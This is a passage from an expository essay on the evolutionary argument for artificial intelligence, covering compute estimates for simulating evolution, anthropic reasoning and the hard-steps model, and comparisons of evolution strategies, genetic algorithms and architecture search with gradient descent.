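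The correction affects their claim that even a century of further progress would not be enough. At 6.7 years for each factor of ten, computing power would grow by a factor of about 10^15 in a century, from the K computer's 10^16 to 10^31. That would be almost exactly enough for the least demanding case in the range they printed, but it falls short of the corrected figure by a factor of about a thousand. They think more hardware, specialised hardware or longer runs could add a few more factors of ten, so the least demanding case might be feasible after a century. The detailed neuron models would still need far more computing power.

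These are the rates needed to finish in one year, and a slower computer could do the same work over a longer time. The total is about 3 × 10^41 operations in the lowest case and 4 × 10^51 in the highest.

### Why the estimate could be far off

The estimate may be much too high because natural selection was not aimed at intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that larger brains have drawbacks, that some selection acted on immune systems instead, and that animals in dangerous environments may die before they can benefit from learning. Evolution can also get stuck in local optima that an engineer would notice and avoid.

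Natural selection also wastes many of its trials. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can't use the effect of one mutation to predict the effect of a similar one. Engineers had already improved on this in a limited way with CMA-ES.

Testing a candidate can also take much less computation than simulating its whole life. The estimate includes every second of every animal's life. If an insect lives for 30 days, and a one-minute test is enough to identify the better brains, testing takes 43,200 times less computation. Theorem-proving and game-playing programs already worked in abstract environments that took little computation to simulate. But a short test is probably narrow, and candidates may pass it without being intelligent, much as GenProg's empty list passed a test for sorting.

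The estimate already includes the shortcut Legg proposed, because it counts only neurons and leaves out the earlier evolution of cells and their chemistry. Skipping that stage therefore can't lower the estimate further. If Baum is right about the genome, the estimate also leaves out some work that engineers would have to repeat or replace.

The estimate may also be too low because it covers brains but not bodies or environments, which natural selection did not have to simulate. An octopus's nervous system is of little use without arms, water and prey, and a realistic simulation of these could take more computation than simulating the brain. Simulating everything down to the smallest physical details would be infeasible. Robots could interact with the real world instead, but only in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom think the robots might need millions of years to repeat important stages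 of evolution.

Shulman and Bostrom think it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely copy nature. They expect one designed to reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving to be more efficient. This is plausible, but nobody had evolved general intelligence in any artificial environment, so there was little evidence about how simple the environment could be. They call their figure an upper bound, but it is one only if the computation saved outweighs the computation needed to simulate bodies and environments. The figure also covers evolution on only one planet. If human intelligence took extraordinary luck, engineers might have to simulate evolution on a vast number of planets.

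Shulman and Bostrom are nearly certain that engineers could make large savings, but they find no good basis for estimating them. They write that these could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). On the corrected figures, savings of 5 orders would still leave the necessary computers 87 to 155 years away at the rate they assume, and savings of 10 orders would leave them 54 to 121 years away. With savings of 25 orders, the K computer would already have been fast enough for all but the most detailed neuron model, and a computer fast enough for that model would have been at most about 21 years away.

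Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the argument from evolutionary algorithms may need computational savings of as many as thirty orders of magnitude, and they doubt that the requirement will fall far enough for the argument to succeed. Savings on that scale would also depend on people who know what to reward, how to encode candidates and which environment to use. The argument was attractive largely because it seemed to need little of this knowledge. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that without an estimate of the savings, its supporters have to rely instead on the argument from problem difficulty, which depends on confidence in human engineers.

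## Whether our own existence shows that intelligence evolves easily

Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that human intelligence was not hard to evolve. The obvious evidence for this is that it evolved on Earth, the one planet whose history people know in detail, but people could observe this even if intelligence almost never evolved. If evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one living planet in 10^1000, it will still do so somewhere in a large enough universe, and the people there will find that evolution produced them, just as people would in a universe where almost every living planet produces intelligence.

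Evidence from our own existence is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises here because only worlds with observers on them are ever observed. A survey of lottery winners has the same problem, since everyone who answers has won, however bad the odds were. Whether human existence carries any information about how easily intelligence evolves depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, and philosophers disagree about that.

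### Two rules and a coin toss

Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading rules with an example. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. Each person is in a separate room, and the rooms are numbered from 1. Everyone knows the setup but can't see or talk to anyone else. One woman then learns that her room is among the first ten. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

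Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she were a random sample from all the observers in her reference class, meaning the group she counts herself as part of. Here that group is everyone God created. Before she learns her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Heads guarantees her a room among the first ten, while tails gives her only a 10 in 1,000 chance of one. By Bayes' rule,

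P(heads | first ten rooms) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), her existence is also evidence. Other things being equal, she should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before she learns her room number she should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning the number then multiplies the odds of heads by a hundred, which brings her back to even odds.

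A drawback of SSA is that its answer depends on the reference class. If the woman counts only people in the first ten rooms, she learns nothing from her room number and the odds stay even. The choice doesn't affect the answer under SIA, because a larger class makes a hypothesis more probable and her situation less typical by exactly the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, try to solve this problem without adopting SIA. Their rule multiplies the probability that someone with a given person's exact memories exists by the probability of picking that person at random from all observers. The first factor grows with the number of people in similar circumstances and the second shrinks with the total population, so the result depends on the proportion of observers in those circumstances. In the coin toss this again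 gives 100/101. They argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough, though they leave the formal theory for later work.

### Why SIA nearly rules out hard evolution

Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that intelligence evolves easily and that it evolves on only one living planet in 10^1000. If it evolves easily, there are about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so SIA makes the easy hypothesis 10^1000 times as probable as the hard one. Biological evidence could hardly change this conclusion. Even if fossils and genetics favoured the hard hypothesis by a factor of 10^24, the odds would still be 10^976 to one in favour of the easy one.

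SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, however. It counts only observers whose evidence matches ours, and we see that intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth and that no aliens have visibly colonised the galaxy. If intelligence arose quickly everywhere, few civilisations would see this. Shulman and Bostrom also consider that advanced civilisations might run vast numbers of simulated observers. A few civilisations could then account for most observers, so intelligence might be considerably rarer than once per solar system. SIA would still rule out a rate as low as one planet in 10^1000.

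Many people find this suspicious, because the conclusion is almost settled before anyone looks at an animal or a fossil. SIA also has a stranger consequence: anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add that SIA would make it hard to reject a theory on which every planet has an absurd number of copies on "other planes". Some defenders of SIA accept such results. SIA gives them strong support for the evolutionary argument's most doubtful premise, but that support comes from a disputed principle of reasoning and depends very little on what evolution did on Earth.

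Whitmire has argued in two recent papers that the existence of life on Earth is informative even without SIA. As *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises his case, people should assess the probability of life on Earth as it stood before life began, when Earth was an ordinary lifeless planet. Life was more likely to appear there if life starts easily. If the same reasoning applied to intelligence, it would favour easy evolution by the same enormous factor as SIA. But nobody picked Earth out in advance. People ask about Earth because they live there, so the planet they ask about would have life on it even if life rarely starts.

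### Octopuses, crows and elephants

If SSA is right, some evidence is unaffected by the selection effect. Observers must find that everything their own ancestors needed evolved at least once, but they need not find that it evolved a second time, or in lineages that didn't lead to them.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and ravens, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food, without having been trained to. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can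 recognise themselves in a mirror.

Repeated evolution of this kind is powerful evidence against extreme difficulty. If an innovation takes β billion years on average and is equally likely to occur at any time, the chance of at least one further occurrence within τ billion years is

1 − e^(−τ/β).

If the average wait is a million billion years, β is a million, and with τ at 0.56 each lineage has a chance of about 6 in 10 million. A second case would then be very surprising, so finding one makes such long waits implausible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply this reasoning to multicellular life, which probably evolved more than 40 times and so can't be astronomically rare.

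Shulman and Bostrom attach three caveats to the evidence from animal intelligence. The first is that octopuses, crows and people may all have benefited from the same luck. They inherited nervous systems from a common ancestor, and nervous systems may have been extraordinarily hard to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some less visible advantage. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but always with opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

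Alternatively, the brains of octopuses or crows may work in ways that don't scale up. Similarly, a chess program beats every human at chess, but nobody can extend it into a general intelligence. If so, the ease with which crow intelligence evolved would be weak evidence about how easily human intelligence evolves.

No other species has reached human-level intelligence, but the first to reach it may prevent others from following. Our being the only one is therefore weaker evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) suggests that humans may have prevented others from following by driving close relatives such as the Neanderthals to extinction. Researchers still debate whether humans caused these extinctions.

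In a set of slides, Shulman reduces the question to three possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step from crow or chimpanzee to human is hard, or the common ancestor happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. We can't tell which is true by comparing animals.

### Carter's argument from timing

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligence is rare. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and on recent estimates the brightening Sun will make it uninhabitable in roughly another 1.1 billion. Carter compared Earth's habitable period with the average time evolution would need to produce a civilisation if planets lasted forever.

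If evolution typically produced a civilisation in much less time than a planet stays habitable, civilisations should usually appear on young planets, but ours didn't. If the two periods were typically about equal, that would be a coincidence, since one depends on biology and the other on the physics of stars. Carter preferred the remaining possibility, that evolution typically needs far longer than planets stay habitable. Most planets would then never produce a civilisation, and the few that did so before time ran out would usually take a large part of the time available, as Earth did.

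*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) uses radioactive half-lives to defend the claim that such coincidences are rare. Only 38 of about 3,000 half-lives (1.3%) fall between a tenth of a year and ten years. But half-lives range over dozens of orders of magnitude, and nobody knows whether evolutionary waiting times do. The comparison also can't show that the two timescales are independent, and later critics of Carter deny that they are.

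### Counting hard steps

Carter proposed that intelligence requires a few hard steps, evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable period. Suppose there are n of them, each possible only after the one before. If step i has a small, constant chance λᵢ per billion years, the probability of completing all n within t billion years is approximately

λ₁ × λ₂ × ... × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

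Only planets that finish within the habitable period T have anyone to ask the question. Dividing by the same expression with T in place of t gives the probability that such a planet finishes by time t:

(t/T)ⁿ.

The rates cancel, so the answer doesn't depend on how hard the steps are. By the same formula, the time left after the last step averages T/(n + 1). For Earth, t is 4.5 billion years and T is 5.6 billion years.

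| Hard steps | Chance of finishing as early as Earth did | Average time left, billion years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 65% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 42% | 1.1 |
| 7 | 22% | 0.7 |
| 12 | 7% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 3 in 10 billion | 0.06 |

Shulman and Bostrom give 21% for seven steps, based on a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that assumes about the same time remaining. Carter first allowed only one or two steps, because he thought life on Earth had another five billion years. With the shorter estimate, researchers have proposed four, five or six steps, and as many as twelve would fit the timing.

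In *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, Hanson (1998) uses an example to show why timing can limit the number of steps but not their difficulty. Someone has one hour to open several locks by trial and error, and we hear about the attempt only if every lock opens. One lock takes ten hours on average and another takes a hundred. In the rare successful attempts, both take similar times to open, because neither is much more likely to open in one minute of the hour than in any other. The same would be true of a lock that takes a million years on average. Similarly, an evolutionary step that took half a billion years on Earth might have an expected waiting time of ten billion years or of 10^100 years.

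### The last few million years

The model does support a conclusion about recent evolution. If there were seven hard steps and the last has only just happened, the other six would be scattered at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them falls within the last 6 million years, since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, is about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer with high confidence that this period contained at most one hard step, which means that human brains can't owe their growth to a long series of improbable accidents.

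However, a single unlikely step may be enough to make the evolution of human intelligence extraordinarily lucky. If the last step was hard, the timing sets no upper limit on how hard it was. The evidence narrows down which steps could have required such luck, but does not rule it out.

The model can also miss one kind of luck. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only one design in a million can ever develop into a human-level brain, and the first design to appear takes over every available niche. Most planets would then lose their chance of human-level intelligence as soon as the first design appeared. The lucky planets would develop at an ordinary pace, so their timing would not reveal how lucky they had been.

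Catastrophes could also weaken the conclusion about recent evolution. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends Carter's model to include catastrophes that undo earlier steps. If catastrophes harm complex life more than simple life, the steps cluster towards the present, so the last 500 million years may contain hard steps that researchers have overlooked.

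### The case that intelligence is rare

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a statistical estimate. They considered four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. For each, they assumed that the expected waiting time could be anything from 10^−14 to 10^10 billion years, with equal probability for every factor of ten. They then updated on the dates in the fossil record, correcting for the fact that only planets where all four transitions occurred have observers.

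| Chance that a planet like Earth completes all four transitions | Probability before using the dates | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| Less than 1 in 10^12 | 61% | 98.6% |
| Less than 1 in 10^24 | 29% | 89% |

Since the observable universe has roughly 10^24 stars, the last row suggests that people may well be alone in it. But much of this result comes from the starting assumptions. The dates are evidence against very short waiting times, because a step that took a billion years probably doesn't take a million on average. But they can't be used to tell long waits from immensely long ones, so the result depends heavily on the upper limit of 10^10 billion years. With a limit of about 16 billion years, the researchers would put a 10% probability on a planet having a better than one-in-ten chance.

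They consider such a low limit unreasonable, because a transition that requires one exact combination of many elements could take almost any length of time, as in the needle-in-a-haystack landscape. The dispute is over whether the real transitions were like this. In the Avida experiment, a function that looked equally improbable evolved readily when simpler functions were also rewarded.

Charles Lineweaver raised a different objection in Inference's *A Lonely Universe*. He doubted that the transitions in Earth's history need to happen elsewhere. If they don't, we can't infer much about other planets from how difficult those transitions were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had argued that if much easier routes to intelligence existed, observers should expect to find one in their own past.

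The evolutionary argument for AI depends more on which evolutionary steps were hard than on whether intelligent life is rare. Engineers don't have to repeat the origin of life, complex cells or sex. If those were the hard steps, civilisations could be extremely rare and the argument could still succeed. It is weakened only if a hard step lies in the evolution of brains.

### Doubts about the hard steps

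Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. Supporters of the hard-steps idea usually choose transitions that seem to have happened only once, such as the origin of complex cells. But a transition may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out and leaving no trace. Plants and algae, for example, descend from a cell that captured a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out early, nobody would know about the second capture. A transition may also have happened only once because the first lineage to make it occupied the niche and kept others out.

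They attribute the timing to changes in the environment. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere reached reliably only about 400 million years ago. Humans could therefore have lived on Earth only during about the last 9% of its history. The late rise in oxygen provides a reason for a long delay, which Carter had written was hard to think of.

If this is right, the hard-step calculation should start when the window opened. People arrived 400 million years later, with 1.1 billion years left, which is 27% of the way through. The chance of completing two hard steps that early is about 7%, and the chance of completing three is about 2%. This favours the evolutionary argument because it is evidence against more than one hard step in the later evolution of brains, though it still allows one.

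Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of the oxygen objection. They assumed that land vertebrates couldn't evolve until oxygen rose 800 million years ago, and that intelligence couldn't evolve until there were land vertebrates. This made faster rates more probable, but over 60% of the probability remained on chances below 1 in 10^12. Again, this partly reflects the very long waiting times they allowed from the start.

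Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-step model. Their explanation leaves open whether the rise of oxygen, which took most of the habitable period, was itself unlikely. They propose looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets. If it is common, several of the early steps were probably easy. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) remarks that their criticism has lessened the impact of a well-known model of alien expansion by Hanson and others, which relies on hard steps.

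Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, reply that the transitions to the genetic code and to symbolic language were hard for a structural reason. These two are close to the ones Carter first suggested. A code is useless without something to interpret it. In a cell, the molecules that read the genetic code are built from instructions written in that code, so the code and its interpreter had to develop together. The paper argues that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads to a stable pairing of code and interpreter, and that small disturbances push a population off those paths.

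They present this as a conjecture, and a mathematical model of a narrow path doesn't show how often real populations would find it. Language matters more here because it could be the one hard step that the timing evidence allows in the last few million years. Researchers disagree about whether language arose suddenly or, like the eye, through many small improvements that were each useful. Even if its origin took great luck, engineers can give a machine an existing language, though they would still have to build a machine able to use it.

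## Evolution against gradient descent in deep learning, 2012 to 2023

Engineers can often use derivatives, which natural selection had to do without. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used backpropagation to train a network that recognised objects in photographs much better than earlier programs. Gradient descent soon became the standard way to train deep networks, which have many layers and usually millions of parameters, far more than NEAT and CMA-ES had worked with. From 2017, researchers tested evolution at this scale, both as a replacement for gradient descent and as a way to design the networks it trains and the rules it uses.

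### The cost of searching without a gradient

The simplest evolution strategy (ES) for a large network keeps one set of parameters, θ. In each generation it makes N copies, adds a different vector of Gaussian noise to each copy, and scores them. The update is

θ ← θ + α × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + ... + F_Nε_N) / (Nσ),

where εᵢ is the i-th noise vector, Fᵢ is the score of the copy with parameters θ + σεᵢ, σ sets the size of the noise, and α sets the length of the step. In other words, the update averages the noise vectors, weighted by their scores. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used this rule with some refinements. They tested every noise vector in both directions, +ε and −ε, which cancels the part of the score that the noise doesn't affect.

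With enough samples, the average points along the gradient. To see how many are needed, suppose the score is a linear function of d parameters. We can rotate the axes so that the gradient points along the first one, scale the score so that the gradient has length 1, and subtract the score of the unchanged parameters from every Fᵢ. Each Fᵢ then becomes σzᵢ, where zᵢ is the first component of εᵢ, so the estimate is the average of the vectors zᵢεᵢ.

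Along the first axis, this is the average of zᵢ², which is about 1. Along each of the other d − 1 axes, it is an average of N products of independent random numbers. The true value there is zero, but the average misses it by about 1/√N. By Pythagoras, the combined squared length of these sideways errors is about d/N. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is the length along the first axis divided by the total length:

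cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + d/N) = √(N / (N + d)).

A cosine of 1 means that the two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

| Parameters | Noise vectors | Cosine with the gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.71 |

With a million parameters and a thousand noise vectors, the estimate points about 88 degrees away from the gradient. Backpropagation gives the whole gradient with about as much computation as three forward passes, one to run the network and the equivalent of about two more to work back through it.

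A poor direction also forces the search to take shorter steps. In a round bowl, the best step in a direction whose cosine with steepest descent is c removes a fraction c² of the squared distance to the bottom. Here c² is about 0.001, so an update that uses a thousand noise vectors removes about 0.1% of that squared distance. ES therefore needs about a million evaluations to make the progress that gradient descent could make in one well-chosen step. A smaller population doesn't help, because each update uses fewer evaluations but makes proportionally less progress.

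A round bowl suits gradient descent unusually well, but the dependence on d holds more generally. Salimans and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the number of steps grows linearly with d, the number of parameters.

In this idealised case, using the gradient is about 300,000 times more efficient. That factor applies only where the score has a useful gradient, so Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of the computation needed to repeat evolution can't simply be divided by it.

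### When most directions don't matter

The number of parameters can greatly overstate the difficulty of a problem. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a linear model that receives every input twice. This doubles the number of parameters, but only the sum of each pair of weights affects the model's predictions, so the problem is no harder.

Sideways errors do no harm in directions that leave the score unchanged. If only k directions affect the score, k replaces d in the formula. A network with a million parameters and a k of 1,000 would need only 1,000 noise vectors for a useful cosine of 0.71. This may be why Salimans and colleagues got slightly better results with the larger of two networks on Atari games. But k is hard to estimate in advance for a new problem.

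A poor estimate can also be good enough if it is right on average. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compared ES with gradient descent on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits for which researchers can compute the gradient. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, report that the 2017 network had around three million parameters and that, with a large enough population, ES could approach the performance of gradient descent. By the formula, even 10,000 noise vectors would give a cosine of only about 0.06 for a network of that size.

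The noise must also be small enough for the linear approximation to hold. A noise vector has a length of about σ√d, so with a million parameters and a σ of 0.01, it moves the whole network about 10 units, even though each parameter typically changes by only 0.01. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves for a broad class of scores that the ES update converges to the true derivative if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the network grows.

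### What evolution strategies gain in return

Evolution strategies can run on many computers with very little communication between them. Each computer generates its noise from a random seed that the others already have, so it only has to send them one number, its score. The others can then reconstruct the noise and compute the same update. Computers that share a gradient must normally send a number for every parameter.

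ES also tolerates delayed rewards. Policy gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning, choose actions partly at random and then make the actions from successful attempts more likely. Each action adds noise to the gradient estimate, so the estimate's variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions in an attempt. ES adds its noise once, before the attempt begins, so this source of variance doesn't grow with the number of actions. Giving later rewards less weight reduces the noise in policy gradients but biases the estimate if actions have lasting effects.

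Salimans and colleagues tested this advantage on the game Pong. They varied how often the network chose an action, from every frame to every fourth frame, and ES learned about equally fast at each setting, in around 100 updates.

The size of the controller and the length of the task determine whether it is harder to search over actions or parameters. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020) describes a case in which trying random actions means searching 6,000 dimensions, while trying random parameters means searching only 17. Searching over parameters can be harder when there are millions of them and the task is short.

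Finally, ES doesn't need a differentiable score. Suppose a controller with one parameter scores 1 if the parameter is above 1, and 0 otherwise. At 0 the derivative is zero, so gradient descent doesn't change the parameter. But if σ is 1, about 16% of noisy copies score 1, and this rises to 18% if the parameter increases to 0.1. Averaging over the noise makes the score smooth, so ES can improve it by raising the parameter. If σ were 0.1, almost no copies would score 1, and ES would have no useful signal either.

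### Walking robots and Atari games

Salimans and colleagues tested ES on simulated robots and on Atari games, which had become standard tests of reinforcement learning. The hardest robot task was making a humanoid figure walk. ES took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores, and 10 minutes on 80 machines with 1,440 cores in total. It therefore ran about 66 times as fast with 80 times as many cores. Established reinforcement learning methods took about a day.

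On Atari games, evolution strategies (ES) trained for about an hour per game on 720 processors, while the published results for A3C, a policy gradient method, had taken a day. ES scored higher on 23 of the 51 games and lower on 28. Some differences were large in each direction, with ES scoring 11,200 to A3C's 106 in Kangaroo and 9.5 to A3C's 552 in Breakout.

ES needed 3 to 10 times as much game data to match A3C on most games. But its total computation was about the same, because it skipped backpropagation and didn't train a second network to predict future rewards. In the robot comparisons, ES needed up to eight times as much data as TRPO, another policy gradient method, on the harder tasks, and as little as a third as much on easy ones.

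The researchers also had to modify the Atari networks, because many randomly perturbed versions took the same action whatever was on the screen, which left selection few differences in behaviour to act on. They normalised the signals inside the network, which made its actions more sensitive to small differences between images.

These results make a good case for ES when simulation takes little compute and many processors are available. They don't contradict the efficiency calculation, because ES saved time by running in parallel, not by using less data. ES would lose much of this benefit on a physical robot, where every trial takes real time.

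### Robots that needed no neural network

The robot tasks may also have been easier than they looked. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, replaced the neural network with a linear controller, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Their "random search" is a simplified evolution strategy that tries each random change in both directions and moves according to the difference in score. They also scaled the inputs to comparable ranges, adjusted the step length to the spread of the scores, and on some tasks ignored the least promising directions.

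On the humanoid, half of 100 runs reached the target score within 21 minutes on a machine with 48 processors. Mania and colleagues estimate that their method used at least 15 times less computation than the earlier ES. On four other robots, it reached the same scores with about 5 to 23 times fewer simulated steps.

The method was less reliable than these averages suggest. Over 100 random seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% on one of the two-legged walkers. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, a gradient-based method scored about 11,500, more than twice the linear controller's score after the same number of steps.

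The standard score gave the humanoid 5 points for every time step in which it didn't fall, so standing still for 1,000 steps earned almost 5,000 points. Partly because of this, the search found controllers that stood still, and Mania and colleagues had to remove the bonus during training.

If a linear controller can solve a task, most of the parameters in a large network probably don't matter for that task. So ES's success on these robots is weak evidence that it could train networks for problems that need millions of parameters.

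### A genetic algorithm with four million parameters

ES still estimates a gradient, though from scores alone. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested a genetic algorithm that doesn't estimate one. The algorithm kept a population of 1,000 networks, each with more than four million parameters. In every generation, the best-scoring networks became parents, and each child was a copy of one parent with Gaussian noise added. The algorithm also carried the best network over unchanged, and it did not use crossover.

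To save memory, the researchers stored each network as a list of the random seeds for its starting parameters and its mutations. Most networks had only tens or hundreds of generations of ancestors, so a few thousand bytes were enough to reconstruct all four million parameters.

They compared the algorithm with ES, A3C and DQN, a method that uses gradients to learn the value of each action. They also tried pure random search, which generated networks at random and kept the best one. The table gives scores for six of the thirteen games.

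| Game | DQN | A3C | ES | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 26,371 | 76,273 |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |

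A3C had the best score on four of the thirteen games, and each of the other three trained methods had the best score on three. The genetic algorithm took about four hours per game on one powerful desktop computer, compared with four days for A3C and seven to ten for DQN. Such and colleagues caution that there were too few runs to establish which method was better on particular games. DQN had also trained on only a fifth as many frames as the other methods.

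Random search beat DQN on three games, ES on three and A3C on six. One network it found for Frostbite jumped between moving ice floes in a long sequence, built an igloo and went inside, and it still scored well when the researchers varied the start of the game. The genetic algorithm did significantly better than random search on nine of the thirteen games, and random search never beat it, so selection contributed something. But good networks for some of these games must be fairly common among random ones, which means that this benchmark, like the robot one, was partly easy even though people had considered it hard.

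The genetic algorithm did worse on the walking humanoid, where it took about 15 times as long as ES to reach a slightly lower score. Such and colleagues had no explanation. Part of the reason may be that selection uses its samples less efficiently than averaging does. If the score is a linear function of four million parameters, the best of 1,000 random mutations has a cosine similarity of about 0.0016 with the gradient, compared with about 0.016 for the ES average of the same 1,000.

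They also gave Lehman and Stanley's deceptive maze to a network of the same size, which saw the maze as an image. The genetic algorithm found the goal when it selected for novelty but got stuck when it selected for reward. ES, DQN and a variant of A3C also got stuck. This suggests that novelty search can work with millions of parameters, at least in a maze.

In 2026, gradient-based methods remain the normal way to train large networks. Qiu and colleagues note that as language models became prominent, ES received much less attention than reinforcement learning, largely because people doubted that it could scale. They also cite a 2024 attempt to fine-tune about 9.5 million parameters of a language network with a genetic algorithm, which did worse than an ordinary gradient method. Researchers still use ES for smaller searches, such as tuning training settings, and since 2025 several groups have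 revived it for large language models.

### Evolving what gradient descent trains

Researchers can also use evolution to choose a network's architecture (its layers and the connections between them) and gradient descent to train the weights. This division suits both methods, because replacing one kind of layer with another has no derivative, and a search over architectures may involve only dozens of choices rather than millions of parameters. The drawback is that scoring each candidate requires training a network.

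*Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017) describes a search that began with very poor networks, each with a single layer. The researchers chose this starting point so that the discoveries would have to come from evolution. The search scored each network by its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten categories.

The next year, *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) gave evolution a narrower task. The networks were stacks of two kinds of small module, and evolution designed only the modules. Each module had five steps, and each step took two earlier results, applied an operation to each, and added the outputs. A mutation changed one operation or one input. People decided how the modules fitted together, how many to stack and how wide to make them.

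The algorithm kept 100 trained networks and repeated four steps:

1. Draw 25 networks at random and choose the most accurate as the parent.
2. Copy its architecture with one random change.
3. Train the new network and measure its accuracy on images held back from training.
4. Add it to the population and remove the oldest network, however accurate it is.

Removing the oldest network instead of the worst reduces the effect of luck in training. Two training runs of the same architecture can end with different accuracies, and a network that was lucky once could otherwise stay in the population and produce offspring for the whole search. When the oldest is removed, an architecture survives only if its descendants keep doing well when gradient descent trains them again.

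The search tested 20,000 architectures on 450 graphics processors in about seven days, or nearly four processor-hours per architecture. The researchers then enlarged the best one, AmoebaNet-A, and trained it on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The enlarged network reached 83.9% accuracy, a record at the time. Real and colleagues describe AmoebaNet-A as the first evolved image classifier to surpass those designed by hand.

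Much of that record came from the network's size. With about 87 million parameters, AmoebaNet-A scored 82.8%. Two architectures from other automated searches scored 82.7% and 82.9%, and the best hand-designed network in the comparison scored 81.5%. Enlarging AmoebaNet-A to 469 million parameters raised its score by 1.1 points, to 83.9%.

The researchers also ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each under the same conditions. Evolution improved fastest at first, but it and reinforcement learning finished about level, both ahead of random search. The networks evolution produced needed less computation to run than those from reinforcement learning.

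### Random architectures catch up

Other researchers soon questioned how much these searches contributed. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested random search with early stopping, which abandons unpromising networks before they finish training. This method did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method, on an image task and a language task. A second version of random search, in which the candidate networks shared weights, produced the best result any architecture search had reported on the language task.

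*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) went further and found that architectures drawn at random, with no search, were very competitive. Experts had designed the collections of possible architectures so well that nearly every member was good. They had put their knowledge into the encoding, much as engineers did when they chose a bent wire for the ST5 antenna.

*Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, uses a simple calculation to show why random search is hard to beat in such a collection. The best of k random architectures will, on average, be in about the top 100/k per cent. A hundred tries therefore reach roughly the top 1 per cent, and if most architectures are almost equally accurate, a better search can add little accuracy.

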